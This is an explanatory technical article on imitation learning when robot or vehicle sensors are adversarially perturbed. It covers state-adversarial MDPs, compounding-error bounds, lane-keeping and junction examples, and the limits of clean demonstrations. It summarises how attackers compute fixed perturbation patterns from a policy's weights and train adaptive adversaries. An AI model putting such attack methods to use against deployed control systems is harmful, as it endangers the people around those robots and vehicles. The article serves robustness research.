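# Imitation learning from clean demonstrations under adversarial sensing

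## Clean recordings and disturbed sensors: the problem defined

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, often a robot or a vehicle, learns a task from recordings of an expert, a person or program that already performs it well. The policy or model trained on these recordings is called the learner. The method suits tasks that are easy to demonstrate but hard to score, such as driving, because nobody can write down in full what a careful driver tries to achieve. The recordings usually come from sessions in which the sensors worked and nobody tampered with them. After deployment, noise, a fault or an attacker may alter the learner's sensor readings, and the learner has to act on them even though the expert never faced anything similar.

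Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, published 200 recordings of a simulated robot arm moving a soda can from one bin to another. One experienced operator made them all by steering the arm remotely, while the software stored images from an external camera and a camera on the wrist. Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, tested Diffusion Policy, a method that produces a motion by removing noise step by step from a random sequence of actions. Trained on such data, it had a success rate of 97 percent over 150 trials. When they added one fixed pattern to every image from both cameras, changing no pixel by more than 16/256 of its range, the success rate fell to zero.

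Random noise with the same upper limit left success at 99 percent in a separate set of runs. The can and the bins were the same throughout, and the arm's own position readings stayed correct. The size of the disturbance therefore explains very little here. The pattern mattered because the researchers had computed it from the policy's weights to raise the policy's error.

### What makes a recording clean

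In a clean demonstration, the recorded observation matches the true state of the world and no attacker was present. Archives of ordinary work, such as driving logs or teleoperation sessions (recordings of a human steering a robot remotely), are mostly clean because the people who collect training data check their cameras, discard broken sessions, and have no reason to attack their own equipment.

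A second reason is that the operator may not be looking at the robot's camera images. *Open-TeleVision* (2024), a paper on a remote-control system for robots, describes a simple arrangement in which the operator watches the workspace directly. If the robot's camera had failed during such a session, the operator would still have acted correctly, because they would not have seen the bad image. The recorded actions are therefore responses to the scene itself, and are linked to the camera images only because the two were stored together.

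Clean recordings can still be incomplete, however. In *Causal Transfer for Imitation Learning and Decision Making under Sensor-shift*, Etesami and Geiger (2020) distinguish between the demonstrator's sensory input, the sensors that record the demonstrator, and the input of the trained agent. In their example, drone footage of motorway traffic does not capture turn signals. If a driver slows down because the car ahead is signalling, the footage shows only that one car slowed and the other changed lane. A naive reading of the data suggests that the other car will always adapt to the driver, and an agent that relies on this can crash.

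Recent robot experiments show the same gap. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, the Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team (2026) found that a policy chose the correct arm only half the time, which is chance, when its demonstrations lacked the visual cue behind the choice. Accuracy rose to 100 percent once the demonstrations included the search for that cue. In *Learning Coordinated Visuomotor Box-Pushing from Solo Demonstrations* (2026), policies did substantially better when the human operators had worked only from the onboard camera stream than when they had watched the robots directly. The sensors were intact in both cases, so a learner can start with less information than the expert had, even before a disturbance removes more.

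### Policies, rewards and imitation

The usual model of such tasks is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each time step the world is in a state s and the agent takes an action a. The world then moves to state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a) and yields a reward r. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for the policy with the highest expected return. In imitation learning the recordings contain states and actions but no rewards.

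Behavioural cloning treats the recordings as an ordinary supervised learning problem: the state is the input and the expert's action is the correct answer. In its simplest form, as Kalra and colleagues write it, training adjusts the network weights θ to minimise

L(θ) = E ‖π_θ(s) − a‖²

with the average E taken over recorded pairs (s, a). Newer methods such as Diffusion Policy replace the squared error with other losses but fit the same pairs. Behavioural cloning needs no simulator and no further contact with the expert. It also places no direct demand on what the policy does with any input outside the recordings.

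Inverse reinforcement learning first infers a reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour, then derives a policy that maximises this reward. The inference is ambiguous because many rewards can explain a single optimal policy, as Hussein, Petrik and colleagues (2021) note in *Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning*. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour equally good.

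Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon proposed in 2016, trains the policy together with a discriminator D, a classifier that estimates whether a state and action came from the expert or from the learner. Chae, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics*, give its objective as

min over π, max over D: E_expert[log D(s, a)] + E_learner[log(1 − D(s, a))]

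Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a discriminator to tell the policy's behaviour from the expert's, and changes the policy until the discriminator no longer can. The learner therefore has to act in the environment or a simulator during training, which behavioural cloning avoids. "Adversarial" refers to this contest between two networks, not to an attack on the sensors, and basic GAIL offers no special protection against such an attack.

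### The state-adversarial MDP

None of these definitions distinguishes the state of the world from what the agent receives. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the distinction with the state-adversarial MDP. This model adds to the ordinary MDP an adversary ν, which turns the true state s into a perturbed observation ν(s), and a set B(s) of observations that the adversary may substitute for s. The agent draws its action from π(a | ν(s)), but the environment still transitions from the true state s.

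The set B(s) keeps the problem meaningful, because an attacker with no limits could replace every observation with a blank. A common choice is all observations within a distance ε of the truth:

B(s) = {ŝ : ‖ŝ − s‖ ≤ ε}

The number ε is the attacker's budget. In the soda-can experiment, pixel values run from 0 to 1, the distance is the largest change to any single pixel, and ε is 0.0625. The "state" in that experiment is the image that an undisturbed camera would have captured, so ν(s) can be an image that no real scene would produce.

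Policy and adversary together form a combined policy, written π∘ν, whose expected return from state s satisfies

V(s) = Σₐ π(a | ν(s)) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

where R is the reward for the transition. The perturbed observation enters this equation in one place only, the choice of action. For a fixed policy and a fixed adversary the combination behaves like any other policy in an ordinary MDP, and standard methods can compute its value. The equation does not depend on how anybody trained π, so it applies to a cloned policy as well as to the reward-trained agents that the authors had in mind. The reward then serves only to score the outcome, for instance one point for a can in the right bin.

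The strongest adversary against a fixed policy is the rule ν that minimises V while staying within B(s). Finding this rule is also an ordinary MDP, in which the attacker's action is the false observation and the attacker's reward is the negative of the agent's. Finding the best policy against an adversary that responds to it is harder, and there may be no policy that is best in every state.

The formal analysis assumes that ν depends only on the current state and does not change over time. Many published attacks fit this assumption, but an attacker who builds up an error slowly over an episode does not. A partially observable MDP, the older model for agents with imperfect sensors, is not a substitute because it draws each observation from fixed probabilities, which can describe a noisy sensor but not a worst-case disturbance.

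### Sensory and physical attacks

An attack on the sensors leaves the world as it was. The difference from a physical attack shows in the probability of a whole trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions in one episode. Without any attack, and with μ₀(s₀) as the probability of the starting state, it is

P(τ) = μ₀(s₀) ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

A sensory attack changes only the policy's factor:

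P(τ) = μ₀(s₀) ∏ₜ π(aₜ | ν(sₜ)) p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

A physical attack moves the world itself from s to some other state φ(s), and both factors change:

P(τ) = μ₀(s₀) ∏ₜ π(aₜ | φ(sₜ)) p(sₜ₊₁ | φ(sₜ), aₜ)

Zhang and colleagues illustrate a sensory attack with a car that plans its route from GPS coordinates and hits a wall because the coordinates are slightly off. If somebody had pushed the car sideways instead, the attack would have been physical, and a correct GPS reading would have shown the car's new position.

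The distinction matters for imitation because φ(s) is a real situation, so an expert can demonstrate what to do in it and further recordings can cover it. In a sensory attack, the right action is still the one for s, but the learner's input indicates something else. Some cases fall between the two. A sticker on a road sign changes the physical world, but cars and pedestrians move almost exactly as before, and nearly all of its effect comes through the camera. For most purposes, it behaves like a sensory attack in which the attacker has limited control over the pixels.

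### From random noise to an adaptive adversary

Disturbances differ in how closely they are tailored to the policy they affect. Random noise is not tailored at all, since each reading carries an independent error, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel over time. Noise can still harm some policies. A recurrent network that Kalra and colleagues tested lifted a small cube in 95 percent of clean trials and in 41 percent of separate trials with random noise, although the results varied widely between runs.

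A constant bias adds the same error b to every reading, ν(s) = s + b, so averaging the readings does not remove it. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* reports a similar case in its calibration experiments, where all 30 trials failed when the deployed robot had the wrong zero point for its joint angles. The wrong zero point may also have shifted the motor commands, so sensor error may not be the only cause of the failures.

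Sensor faults include a dead pixel row, a black image and a camera that keeps sending the same frame. They fit the formal model badly because a black image lies far outside any small budget ε, and a frozen frame depends on a past state, which the model rules out by assuming that ν is memoryless. A fault isn't aimed at the policy, but it can be large enough to do more harm than a small deliberate attack.

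The next kind is a fixed perturbation that an attacker computes in advance, such as the pattern in the soda-can experiment. Kalra and colleagues began with an all-zero pattern δ and added it to the recorded images. They calculated which direction of change in each pixel of δ would raise the policy's training loss, changed the pixels slightly in those directions, cut δ back to the budget, and repeated. At run time the attacker only has to add the finished pattern to each camera image. In this version, computing the pattern requires the policy's weights and a set of demonstrations, which can be the clean recordings used to train the policy.

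An adaptive adversary chooses a new alteration at every step. Simple versions follow the gradient of the loss for the current image to cause the largest immediate error they can, whether or not it matters for the task. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) instead used reinforcement learning to train a second network to minimise the agent's return over the whole episode. On two simulated walking robots, an earlier strong attack made the agent fail and collect less than a tenth of its normal reward, while the learned adversary made it walk in the wrong direction and receive a large negative reward. Training the adversary required running the agent many times, but not access to its weights. These agents had learned from rewards, not demonstrations, so the figures do not apply directly to cloned policies.

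The same paper gives an example without a neural network. An agent on a small grid follows an optimal route to its goal, but the adversary can repeatedly send it into a trap by reporting a neighbouring cell instead of the true one. Part of the weakness can therefore lie in the plan itself, and a less sensitive network would not remove that part.

For a given policy and budget, the strongest adaptive adversary does at least as much damage as noise, bias or a fixed pattern within that budget, because it can choose any of them. The milder disturbances have no fixed order of severity, so a policy may tolerate noise but fail under a bias, or the reverse.

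### Corrupted demonstrations and changed dynamics

Two other lines of research are also called robust imitation learning. The first deals with bad examples in the training data. Hussein and colleagues weight each demonstration and push the weights of adversarial ones towards zero, while *Divide and Repair* (Dasgupta, 2023) considers malicious experts who alter parts of their demonstrations and tries to save the usable remainder. The second keeps the sensors intact and changes the physics. Chae and colleagues vary gravity and mass, and *Balance Equation-based Distributionally Robust Offline Imitation Learning* (Agrawal, Jain and colleagues, 2025) prepares a policy for altered dynamics using only recordings from the original ones. The policy still receives the true state in both of these studies, so they don't show whether it can handle false observations. Filtering the training data doesn't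 help either when the data are already clean. The calibration experiments with real robots show that errors at training and deployment can have very different effects. Training data with mixed calibrations still gave 66.7 percent success provided that some of the recordings matched the deployed robot, whereas miscalibrating the deployed robot left no successes.

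## How a small sensor error becomes a failed task

A single altered reading need not ruin a task, but it leads to a slightly wrong action, which moves the robot or car into a true state that the expert did not visit. The learner has no recordings of that state, so it may choose badly there even with perfect sensors. The next altered reading adds another error, and the cycle repeats. The learner's own mistakes can start the same cycle without an attacker, and researchers have studied that version for much longer.

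### Clean error, sensitivity and feedback

Let π* be the expert's policy, and let actions be numbers such as steering angles. In a true state s, the learner's action differs from the expert's by

π(ν(s)) − π*(s) = [π(s) − π*(s)] + [π(ν(s)) − π(s)]

The error in the policy's action has two parts. The first is the clean error, which the learner would make with working sensors. The second is the effect of the altered reading, which depends on how sensitive the policy is to its input. The policy's Lipschitz constant L measures this sensitivity as the largest ratio of change in output to change in input. If the reading changes by at most ε, the effect on the action is at most Lε. Training on clean demonstrations reduces the clean error in the recorded states, but the training loss contains no term for L.

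When a sensor error causes a policy to take a wrong action, the environment's dynamics determine whether the effect grows. A cart on a flat floor stays where a wrong push leaves it, while a pole balanced on its end keeps falling. A policy that makes only small errors on clean observations can therefore still fail, because it is too sensitive to sensor errors or because the environment amplifies its mistakes.

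*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a linear model that learned to steer a car in a racing video game from screen images. The model's error on held-out images was close to its training error, but the car still fell off the track three or four times per lap, and more recordings didn't fix this. Once the car had drifted towards the edge, the images no longer resembled the training data, and the next steering error was likely to be larger. The falls almost stopped when the teacher also labelled images from the model's own driving, a method called DAgger. *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control* (2026) describes the same drift in the steering of road vehicles, where mismatches accumulate even if the error at each moment is small.

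### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how fast such errors can grow when the sensors work. Suppose that a task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and that the learner's action differs from the expert's with probability e, averaged over the states the expert visits. If J is the expected total cost, then, in the form given by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*,

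J(π) ≤ J(π*) + eT²

The bound follows from looking at the learner's first mistake. Imagine that the learner and a deterministic expert start in the same state and meet the same chance events. Until they first disagree, they visit the same states, so the error rate from the expert's states applies. Let eₜ be the probability of a mistake at step t in those states. The probability that the first mistake happens at step t is then at most eₜ. After that the recordings provide no information, so the derivation assumes the maximum cost of 1 for each of the T − t + 1 steps that are left, counting step t itself. The extra cost is at most

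Σₜ eₜ(T − t + 1) ≤ T Σₜ eₜ = eT²

because the eₜ average to e. If mistakes are equally likely at every step, the left-hand sum is eT(T + 1)/2, which is about half as large but still quadratic.

With e = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound eT² is 100. If errors did not compound, the learner would make one mistake per episode on average, for a cost of 1. The cost of a 100-step episode can't exceed 100 anyway, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for a learner that agrees with the expert 99 percent of the time.

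Real tasks can be much milder than this, but quadratic growth does occur. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction problem in which the expected number of mistakes is

T/2 + 1/2 − [1 − (1 − 2e)ᵀ⁺¹]/(4e)

For the same e and T, the formula gives about 29. It applies to a two-valued sequence in which one mistake makes all later predictions wrong until another mistake reverses the effect.

They also prove a linear bound, uTe, for the extra cost, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. u is small if the expert can bring the car back to the centre within a few steps. However, e must now be the error rate in the states that the learner itself visits, which the expert's recordings do not supply. Bagnell suggests reading T as an effective horizon, the time over which one mistake can still have consequences, rather than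 as the literal number of decisions.

### What an adversary changes in the bound

The derivation still works for the combined policy π∘ν if we replace e with the probability that π(ν(s)) differs from π*(s) in the expert's states. Clean recordings don't measure this probability. It can be close to 1 for a policy whose clean error rate is 0.01, because the adversary breaks the assumption that a state produces the same input in deployment as in the recordings.

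An adversary can also time mistakes for the worst moment, when random mistakes would rarely fall. Suppose it interferes only at the first of 100 steps, and the learner otherwise copies the expert perfectly in the expert's states. The average error rate in those states is still 0.01, but if the car never recovers, all 100 steps count as failures.

The linear bound also relies on how well the expert would recover with a correct view of the world, which is a weakness. After an attack, the learner is still in control and may still be receiving false readings, so it can drive further off course from a position that the expert could easily correct.

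### A lane-keeping example

Consider a car whose offset from the centre of its lane is x metres. At each step it moves sideways by a, so that x′ = x + a. The learner steers with

a = −k(x + δ)

where k is the strength of its correction and δ is the error in the measured offset. The attacker's budget is ε = 0.1, so |δ| is at most 0.1. Substituting the action gives

x′ = (1 − k)x − kδ

The expert drove well, so all the recordings come from near x = 0, where the correct action is close to zero. At exactly x = 0, every value of k fits perfectly. If the recorded offsets never exceed 1 centimetre, policies with k = 0.5 and k = 1.8 differ by at most 1.3 centimetres in any recorded action. Their clean error therefore differs little. However, each policy's sensitivity is k, and the environment multiplies an existing offset by 1 − k at each step, so the two policies respond differently to a sensor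 error.

When k = 0.5, half of any offset disappears at each step. The attacker does best with a constant error, which moves the car to an offset of 0.1 metres and keeps it there.

When k = 1.8, the car overcorrects, so an offset of x becomes −0.8x, on the other side of the centre. The attacker can exploit this by always exaggerating the current offset by 0.1 metres. If the car starts at the centre, the first false reading moves it 0.18 metres to one side. It then moves to 0.32 metres on the other side, then 0.44 on the first. After t steps its distance from the centre is 0.9(1 − 0.8ᵗ) metres, which reaches 0.80 after ten steps and approaches 0.9. A car 1.8 metres wide in a 3.6-metre lane has only 0.9 metres of room on either side, so errors of 0.1 metres are enough to bring it almost to the edge of the lane.

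For k = 2.1, each step multiplies the offset by −1.1, so its size grows without limit after any disturbance, even if the sensors then work perfectly.

The table below, calculated from the equation above, compares the worst attack with two milder disturbances of the same maximum size. The noise is independent at each step and uniform between −0.1 and 0.1.

| Correction k | Worst lasting offset | Lasting offset under constant bias of 0.1 | Standard deviation under random noise |
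|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 m | 0.1 m | 0.03 m |
| 1.8 | 0.9 m | 0.1 m | 0.17 m |
| 1.9 | 1.9 m | 0.1 m | 0.25 m |
| 2.1 | unlimited | unlimited | unlimited |

A constant bias does little harm at k = 1.8 because the car settles where the measured offset is zero. Random noise is worse, but it can push the car close to 0.9 metres only if many consecutive errors are near their maximum size and alternate in sign. At any given step, the car has a less than 1 in 20,000 chance of being more than 0.8 metres from the centre. A test drive with random noise would probably never show such an offset, but the attacker produces it in ten steps.

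Noise tests also understate the difference between policies. Between k = 1.8 and k = 1.9, the worst offset under attack more than doubles, but the standard deviation under noise rises by less than half. An attack makes the deviations add up, so the worst offset is 0.1k/(1 − |1 − k|). With independent noise, the variances add up, so the standard deviation is σk/√(1 − (1 − k)²), where σ is the standard deviation of one sensor error. As k approaches 2, the worst offset grows much faster than the standard deviation. A policy can therefore pass a noise test by a wide margin even when it is close to the point where an attack would push it off the road.

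### Why continuous actions are harder to copy

The quadratic bound counts a mistake whenever the learner's action is not identical to the expert's. This works for a choice between a few buttons, but a learned steering angle almost never equals the expert's exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives an example in which n noise-free samples reduce the average distance from the correct action to about 1/n, while the probability of not matching it exactly stays at 1. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra) improves on the quadratic bound, and with a suitable training loss, the length of the task may not worsen imitation at all. But for continuous actions, both bounds depend on an error rate that no learner can make small.

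Their own analysis measures distances between actions and uses a strong form of stability. Take two runs of the same system, one with states s and actions a, the other with states z and actions b. The system is stable if there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ < 1 such that

‖sₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖ ≤ Cρᵗ‖s₁ − z₁‖ + C Σₖ ρᵗ⁻ᵏ‖aₖ − bₖ‖

with the sum over steps 1 to t. The effect of an old difference shrinks by the factor ρ at each step. If this holds for the environment alone, the system is open-loop stable. If it holds with a policy in control, and a and b are disturbances added to the policy's actions, it is closed-loop stable.

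One might expect imitation to be safe when the environment is stable both alone and under the expert's control. Simchowitz and colleagues prove otherwise. They construct problems with smooth dynamics and a smooth, deterministic expert, in which the learner doesn't know the dynamics and can't practise. With n recordings, the error on the expert's states can fall to some small value eₙ. Yet for any learning method that returns a "simple" policy, at least one of these problems gives an execution error of at least

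c · min(1.05ᵀeₙ, 1/(ML²))

where c is a constant and M limits how sharply the policy curves. Over 100 steps, 1.05ᵀ is about 130. A simple policy is smooth, has no memory, and adds the same kind of randomness in every state, if it adds any. The result covers behavioural cloning as well as inverse reinforcement learning without further access to the environment.

The proof uses two possible worlds that produce identical recordings of the expert. The recordings contain no information about one direction of the state space, so the learner has to choose a feedback strength g there without knowing which world it is in. In the first world, a small error in this direction is multiplied at each step by 1 + μ + g, and in the second by g − (1 − μ/4), where μ is a fixed number between 0 and 1/2. These multipliers differ by more than 2, so they cannot both lie between −1 and 1, and the error grows in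 at least one world whatever g is. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but then the learner would not be copying the expert in the directions that the recordings do show.

In simulations of this construction, a cloned policy's execution error rose during training while its error on held-out recordings fell. Purely random actions eventually did better than every learned policy because the stable environment kept cancelling their effects. Diffusion Policy did better than ordinary cloning, possibly because its randomness can vary with the state.

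If the environment itself may be unstable, the error can grow like 2ᵀ, up to a fixed ceiling, for every method that learns only from expert recordings, even if its policy has memory. This theorem assumes that the state has enough dimensions relative to the length of the task. The same paper also shows that plain cloning of a smooth policy avoids exponential growth if the expert keeps the system stable and the expert's own states are sufficiently spread out.

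### Action chunking

Many robot policies use action chunking, which means they predict a sequence of actions and carry out several of them before reading the sensors again. People often argue that this helps because fewer decisions leave fewer opportunities for errors to compound, a claim that *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) sets out to test. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) give a different explanation, based on stability, in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*.

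In an open-loop stable environment, a deviation shrinks while the robot carries out a fixed sequence of actions, but frequent feedback from an imperfect policy can make it grow. As a rough illustration, suppose the policy's reaction to a deviation can enlarge it tenfold, and the environment then multiplies it by 0.8 at each step. After 11 steps the shrinkage outweighs the enlargement, so carrying out actions in chunks of that length, without feedback within a chunk, makes the whole process stable. In the theorem, the required chunk length grows only logarithmically with the stability constants and the policy's Lipschitz constant.

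The theorem assumes that the true environment is open-loop stable, that the policies have a bounded Lipschitz constant, and that the learner's planned actions would be stable in the dynamics it implicitly assumes, even if those dynamics are wrong. The squared distance from the expert's trajectory is then at most a constant times the squared error on the expert's data, however long the task lasts. The robot has to carry out the chunk for this to work. Predicting a long sequence but using only its first action does not help.

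Robot arms often meet the first condition because a low-level controller pulls the arm to each commanded position. The lane-keeping car does not, because its offset remains if it stops steering. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that is not open-loop stable, chunking made performance much worse.

For such systems, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues analyse recordings in which random noise disturbs the expert's movements but the labels remain the expert's intended actions. If half the recordings are of this kind and half are ordinary, the environment is smooth, and the expert keeps it stable, then the error bound grows linearly with T. This is consistent with the 2ᵀ result, which applies only to undisturbed expert data.

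### From clean theory to attacked sensors

All of these theorems concern clean deployment, in which the learner acts on the true state, or on the true state at the start of each chunk. The negative results still apply under adversarial sensing, because an adversary can always leave the readings unchanged, but the positive results don't automatically carry over. Noise during recording moves the robot into new true states, but the observations of those states are still correct. With chunking, one altered image can affect every action in the chunk.

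The stability inequality does give a limit for attacked sensors if the learner's own closed loop is stable. The attack changes each action by at most Lε, and adding up the shrinking effects over time gives

deviation from the unattacked run ≤ CLε/(1 − ρ)

This limit holds for every adversary within the budget, including one that reacts to each state. In the lane-keeping example, C = 1, L = k and ρ = |1 − k|, so the limit is exactly 0.1 metres for k = 0.5 and 0.9 metres for k = 1.8. The limit compares the attacked learner with the same learner under clean sensing, so any clean imitation error must be added. Certificates for smooth policies also depend on limiting L, but a small L does not keep this limit small if ρ is close to 1.

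Cloned policies may not meet the stability condition. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) tested diffusion policies on three collections of simulated manipulation tasks. The policies had learned only from expert demonstrations, with no disturbed states or examples of recovery. At one test setting, only 3 to 88 of the sampled moments per task were confidently stable in closed loop, while hundreds were not. The limit above therefore offers no assurance for most of the moments tested, even against a very small sensor error.

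## What clean demonstrations cannot teach

Every bound on compounding error compares the learner with the expert, who acted on a correct view of the world. This comparison makes sense if the learner can do no better than copy the expert. But copying may not be the best strategy when an attacker tampers with the sensor, because the expert knew the true state and the learner doesn't. A learner can then copy the expert's rule perfectly and still do worse than one that takes no action.

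### The expert-robustness assumption

Copying the expert remains the right aim if the expert would have acted the same way on the altered observation:

π*(ν(s)) = π*(s) for every state s and every ν(s) in B(s)

The proof behind one method that keeps querying the expert during training relies on this expert-robustness assumption. A stop sign with a sticker on it satisfies the assumption, because a human driver still recognises the sign and brakes. The attacked images in the soda-can experiment probably do too, since a person would presumably still have seen a can and two bins. If so, the expert's action was still correct, and the policy failed because it was too sensitive to its input.

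When actions are continuous, an expert almost never takes exactly the same action on a wrong reading as on the correct one. For example, a lane-keeping expert that corrects half of its measured offset at each step will steer 5 centimetres wrong if the reading is off by 10 centimetres. In such tasks, it is more useful to assume that the two actions differ only slightly.

The assumption fails when the adversary can make two states that need different actions look alike. If an observation o could come from either s₁ or s₂, the assumption requires π*(s₁) = π*(o) = π*(s₂), which is impossible when the two actions differ. An adversary that can send any observation within ε of the truth can confuse states up to 2ε apart by sending the point halfway between them. If it can only present one state as the other, the states can be at most ε apart.

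### A junction with two look-alike states

Suppose a car reaches a junction where the correct turn is sometimes left and sometimes right. A correct turn scores 1, a wrong turn scores −10, and stopping scores 0.3. The adversary can make either case look like the other.

The expert saw the junction clearly, always turned the correct way and earned 1. A learner that follows the same rule sees the opposite picture every time, so it turns the wrong way and earns −10. If it ignores the picture and flips a coin, it averages −4.5. If it stops, it earns 0.3 whatever the adversary does. No policy can guarantee more than 0.3 in both states, because the adversary can show the same picture in both. The learner then acts the same way in both states, and turning in either direction averages −4.5 across them.

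An expert with a clear view had no reason to stop, so the recordings contain no example of stopping, and more trips would not add one. The recordings would look the same if stopping earned −20, say because the car behind would hit the learner's car. The coin flip would then be the best of the three choices. Since the two versions of the task produce identical demonstrations but need different responses to the attack, no method that uses only the demonstrations can be right in both. The demonstrations don't include the reward for actions that the expert rejected, and whether anyone can infer it from the expert's choices is a separate problem.

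*Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Sun and Zheng, 2024) gives a rule that does make the agent stop. For each action, the agent finds the lowest value the action would have in any true state that could have produced its observation, then takes the action for which this lowest value is highest. At the junction, the lowest values are −10 for left, −10 for right and 0.3 for stopping. The rule needs a table or network of action values, which Sun and Zheng's agent learns from rewards in an undisturbed environment.

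When the sensors work, stopping earns the car 0.7 less per visit than following the expert's rule. If an attacker swaps the picture on a fraction q of visits, the expert's rule earns 1 − 11q on average, which is more than the 0.3 from stopping as long as q is below about 6 percent. The better target therefore also depends on how often attacks happen, and recordings made without an attacker contain no information about that.

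### Optimal policies in state-adversarial MDPs

In an ordinary MDP, some policy is always best in every state, and it can be deterministic. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the state-adversarial MDP, proved that neither guarantee holds there. Their counterexample has three states, S₁, S₂ and S₃, arranged in a circle, and two actions. "Stay" earns 1 in S₂ and S₃ but nothing in S₁. "Move" goes to the next state and earns 1 only when leaving S₁. The discount factor is 0.99, so earning 1 at every step gives a discounted total of 100. The adversary can make any state look like any other.

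| Policy | Return from S₁ | Return from S₂ | Return from S₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best clean policy, no attack | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Best clean policy, attacked | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flip, attacked | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always stay, attacked | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move, attacked | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |

The best clean policy moves out of S₁ and then stays where it is. The adversary defeats it by showing S₁ as S₂ and the other two states as S₁, so the agent always takes the action that earns nothing. The same attack works against every deterministic policy that uses both actions. The other two deterministic policies, "always stay" and "always move", each do worse than the coin flip from at least one starting state, so no deterministic policy is at least as good as the coin flip from every starting state.

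Even when random policies are allowed, no policy is best from every state. To match the 100 that "always stay" earns from S₂ and S₃, a policy must always stay when it sees S₂ or S₃. If it ever moves on seeing S₁, the adversary can show it S₁ while it is in one of the other two states, and its return there drops below 100. So it must always stay, which earns nothing from S₁, where the coin flip earns 50. The junction also has no policy that is best in every state, since "always left" earns 1 in one state and "always right" earns 1 in the other, but no policy earns 1 in both under attack. *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) proves the corresponding result for teams of agents.

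The three-state example also differs from the junction in what the recordings lack, which is any random choice between actions. An expert who started in every state would demonstrate both actions, so a learner could build the coin flip from recorded moves, but nothing in the data suggests mixing them at random.

Zhang and colleagues do give an upper limit on the damage to a fixed policy. Let D be the largest change in action probabilities, measured as total variation distance, that any permitted observation can cause. The return lost to the strongest adversary is then at most αD, where

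α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · max|R|

For γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, α is about 19,800. No policy in the three-state example can lose more than 100, so the limit is informative only if the attack shifts the action probabilities by less than about half a percentage point. A small loss also doesn't imply a good return. The adversary can't lower the coin-flip policy's return, because that policy ignores the observation, but the return is only half of what is possible with clean sensors.

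These results cover policies without memory. In *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026) proved for the three-state example that even a policy that uses all its past observations can't be best from every starting state. They also showed that some policy has the highest worst-case return if the probabilities of the starting states are fixed, the state and action sets are finite, and both sides may use their full history. Which policy is best depends on those probabilities. If 95 percent of the cars at the junction need to turn left, "always left" earns 0.45 on average and beats stopping, but if the two states are equally common, stopping is best.

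Memory can help either the agent or the attacker. In a two-step game that Kaplowitz and colleagues constructed, the agent's value fell from 0.25 to 0 when both players could use memory. In a short version of the Atari game Freeway, it rose from 0.76 to 0.82, compared with 0.86 without an attacker. Their exact method is practical only for short tasks, because every two extra steps multiplied the computing time by 20 to 30 on randomly generated games.

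### Experts who see more than the learner

The junction resembles an older problem in which nobody attacks the sensors but the expert has information that the learner will never have. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call the resulting difference between the two policies the imitation gap. They prove that a learner trained with the usual classification loss, and flexible enough to fit the data perfectly, ends up with

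π(o) = E[π*(S) | o]

where S is the true state. The learner reproduces the average of the expert's behaviour over all the states that it can't tell apart.

In their example, an agent faces N doors. The first hides a reward of 1 but opens only with a code, which the agent would have to find by trial and error. One of the others, chosen at random each time, hides a reward of 2, and each of the rest gives a reward of −2. The expert knows which door hides the 2 and walks straight through it. An imitator without this knowledge picks at random among the N − 1 doors that need no code and earns −2(N − 3)/(N − 1) on average, which is about −1.6 for ten doors. The best choice without the expert's knowledge is the coded door, but the demonstrations never show that choice, just as they never show stopping at the junction.

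Expert demonstrations can also leave out searching. Weihs and colleagues describe a corridor with the goal at one end and an agent that starts in the middle. The expert knows which end has the goal and goes there. An agent that can only see nearby cells should walk to one end and turn back if the goal isn't there, but the imitator steps left or right at random until it sees an end. If each end is 20 cells from the start and the imitator sees one cell ahead, it takes 361 steps on average to see an end, whereas a systematic search reaches the goal in at most 58.

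Adding swapped pictures to the training data, each labelled with the expert's correct action, only partly repairs the junction policy. If true and swapped pictures are equally common, each picture appears as often with "left" as with "right". By the averaging result, the best fit is then the coin flip, which raises the return under attack from −10 to −4.5 but not to 0.3. If the policy instead outputs a steering angle and is trained with a squared loss, the outcome may be worse, because the average of a left turn and a right turn is driving straight on.

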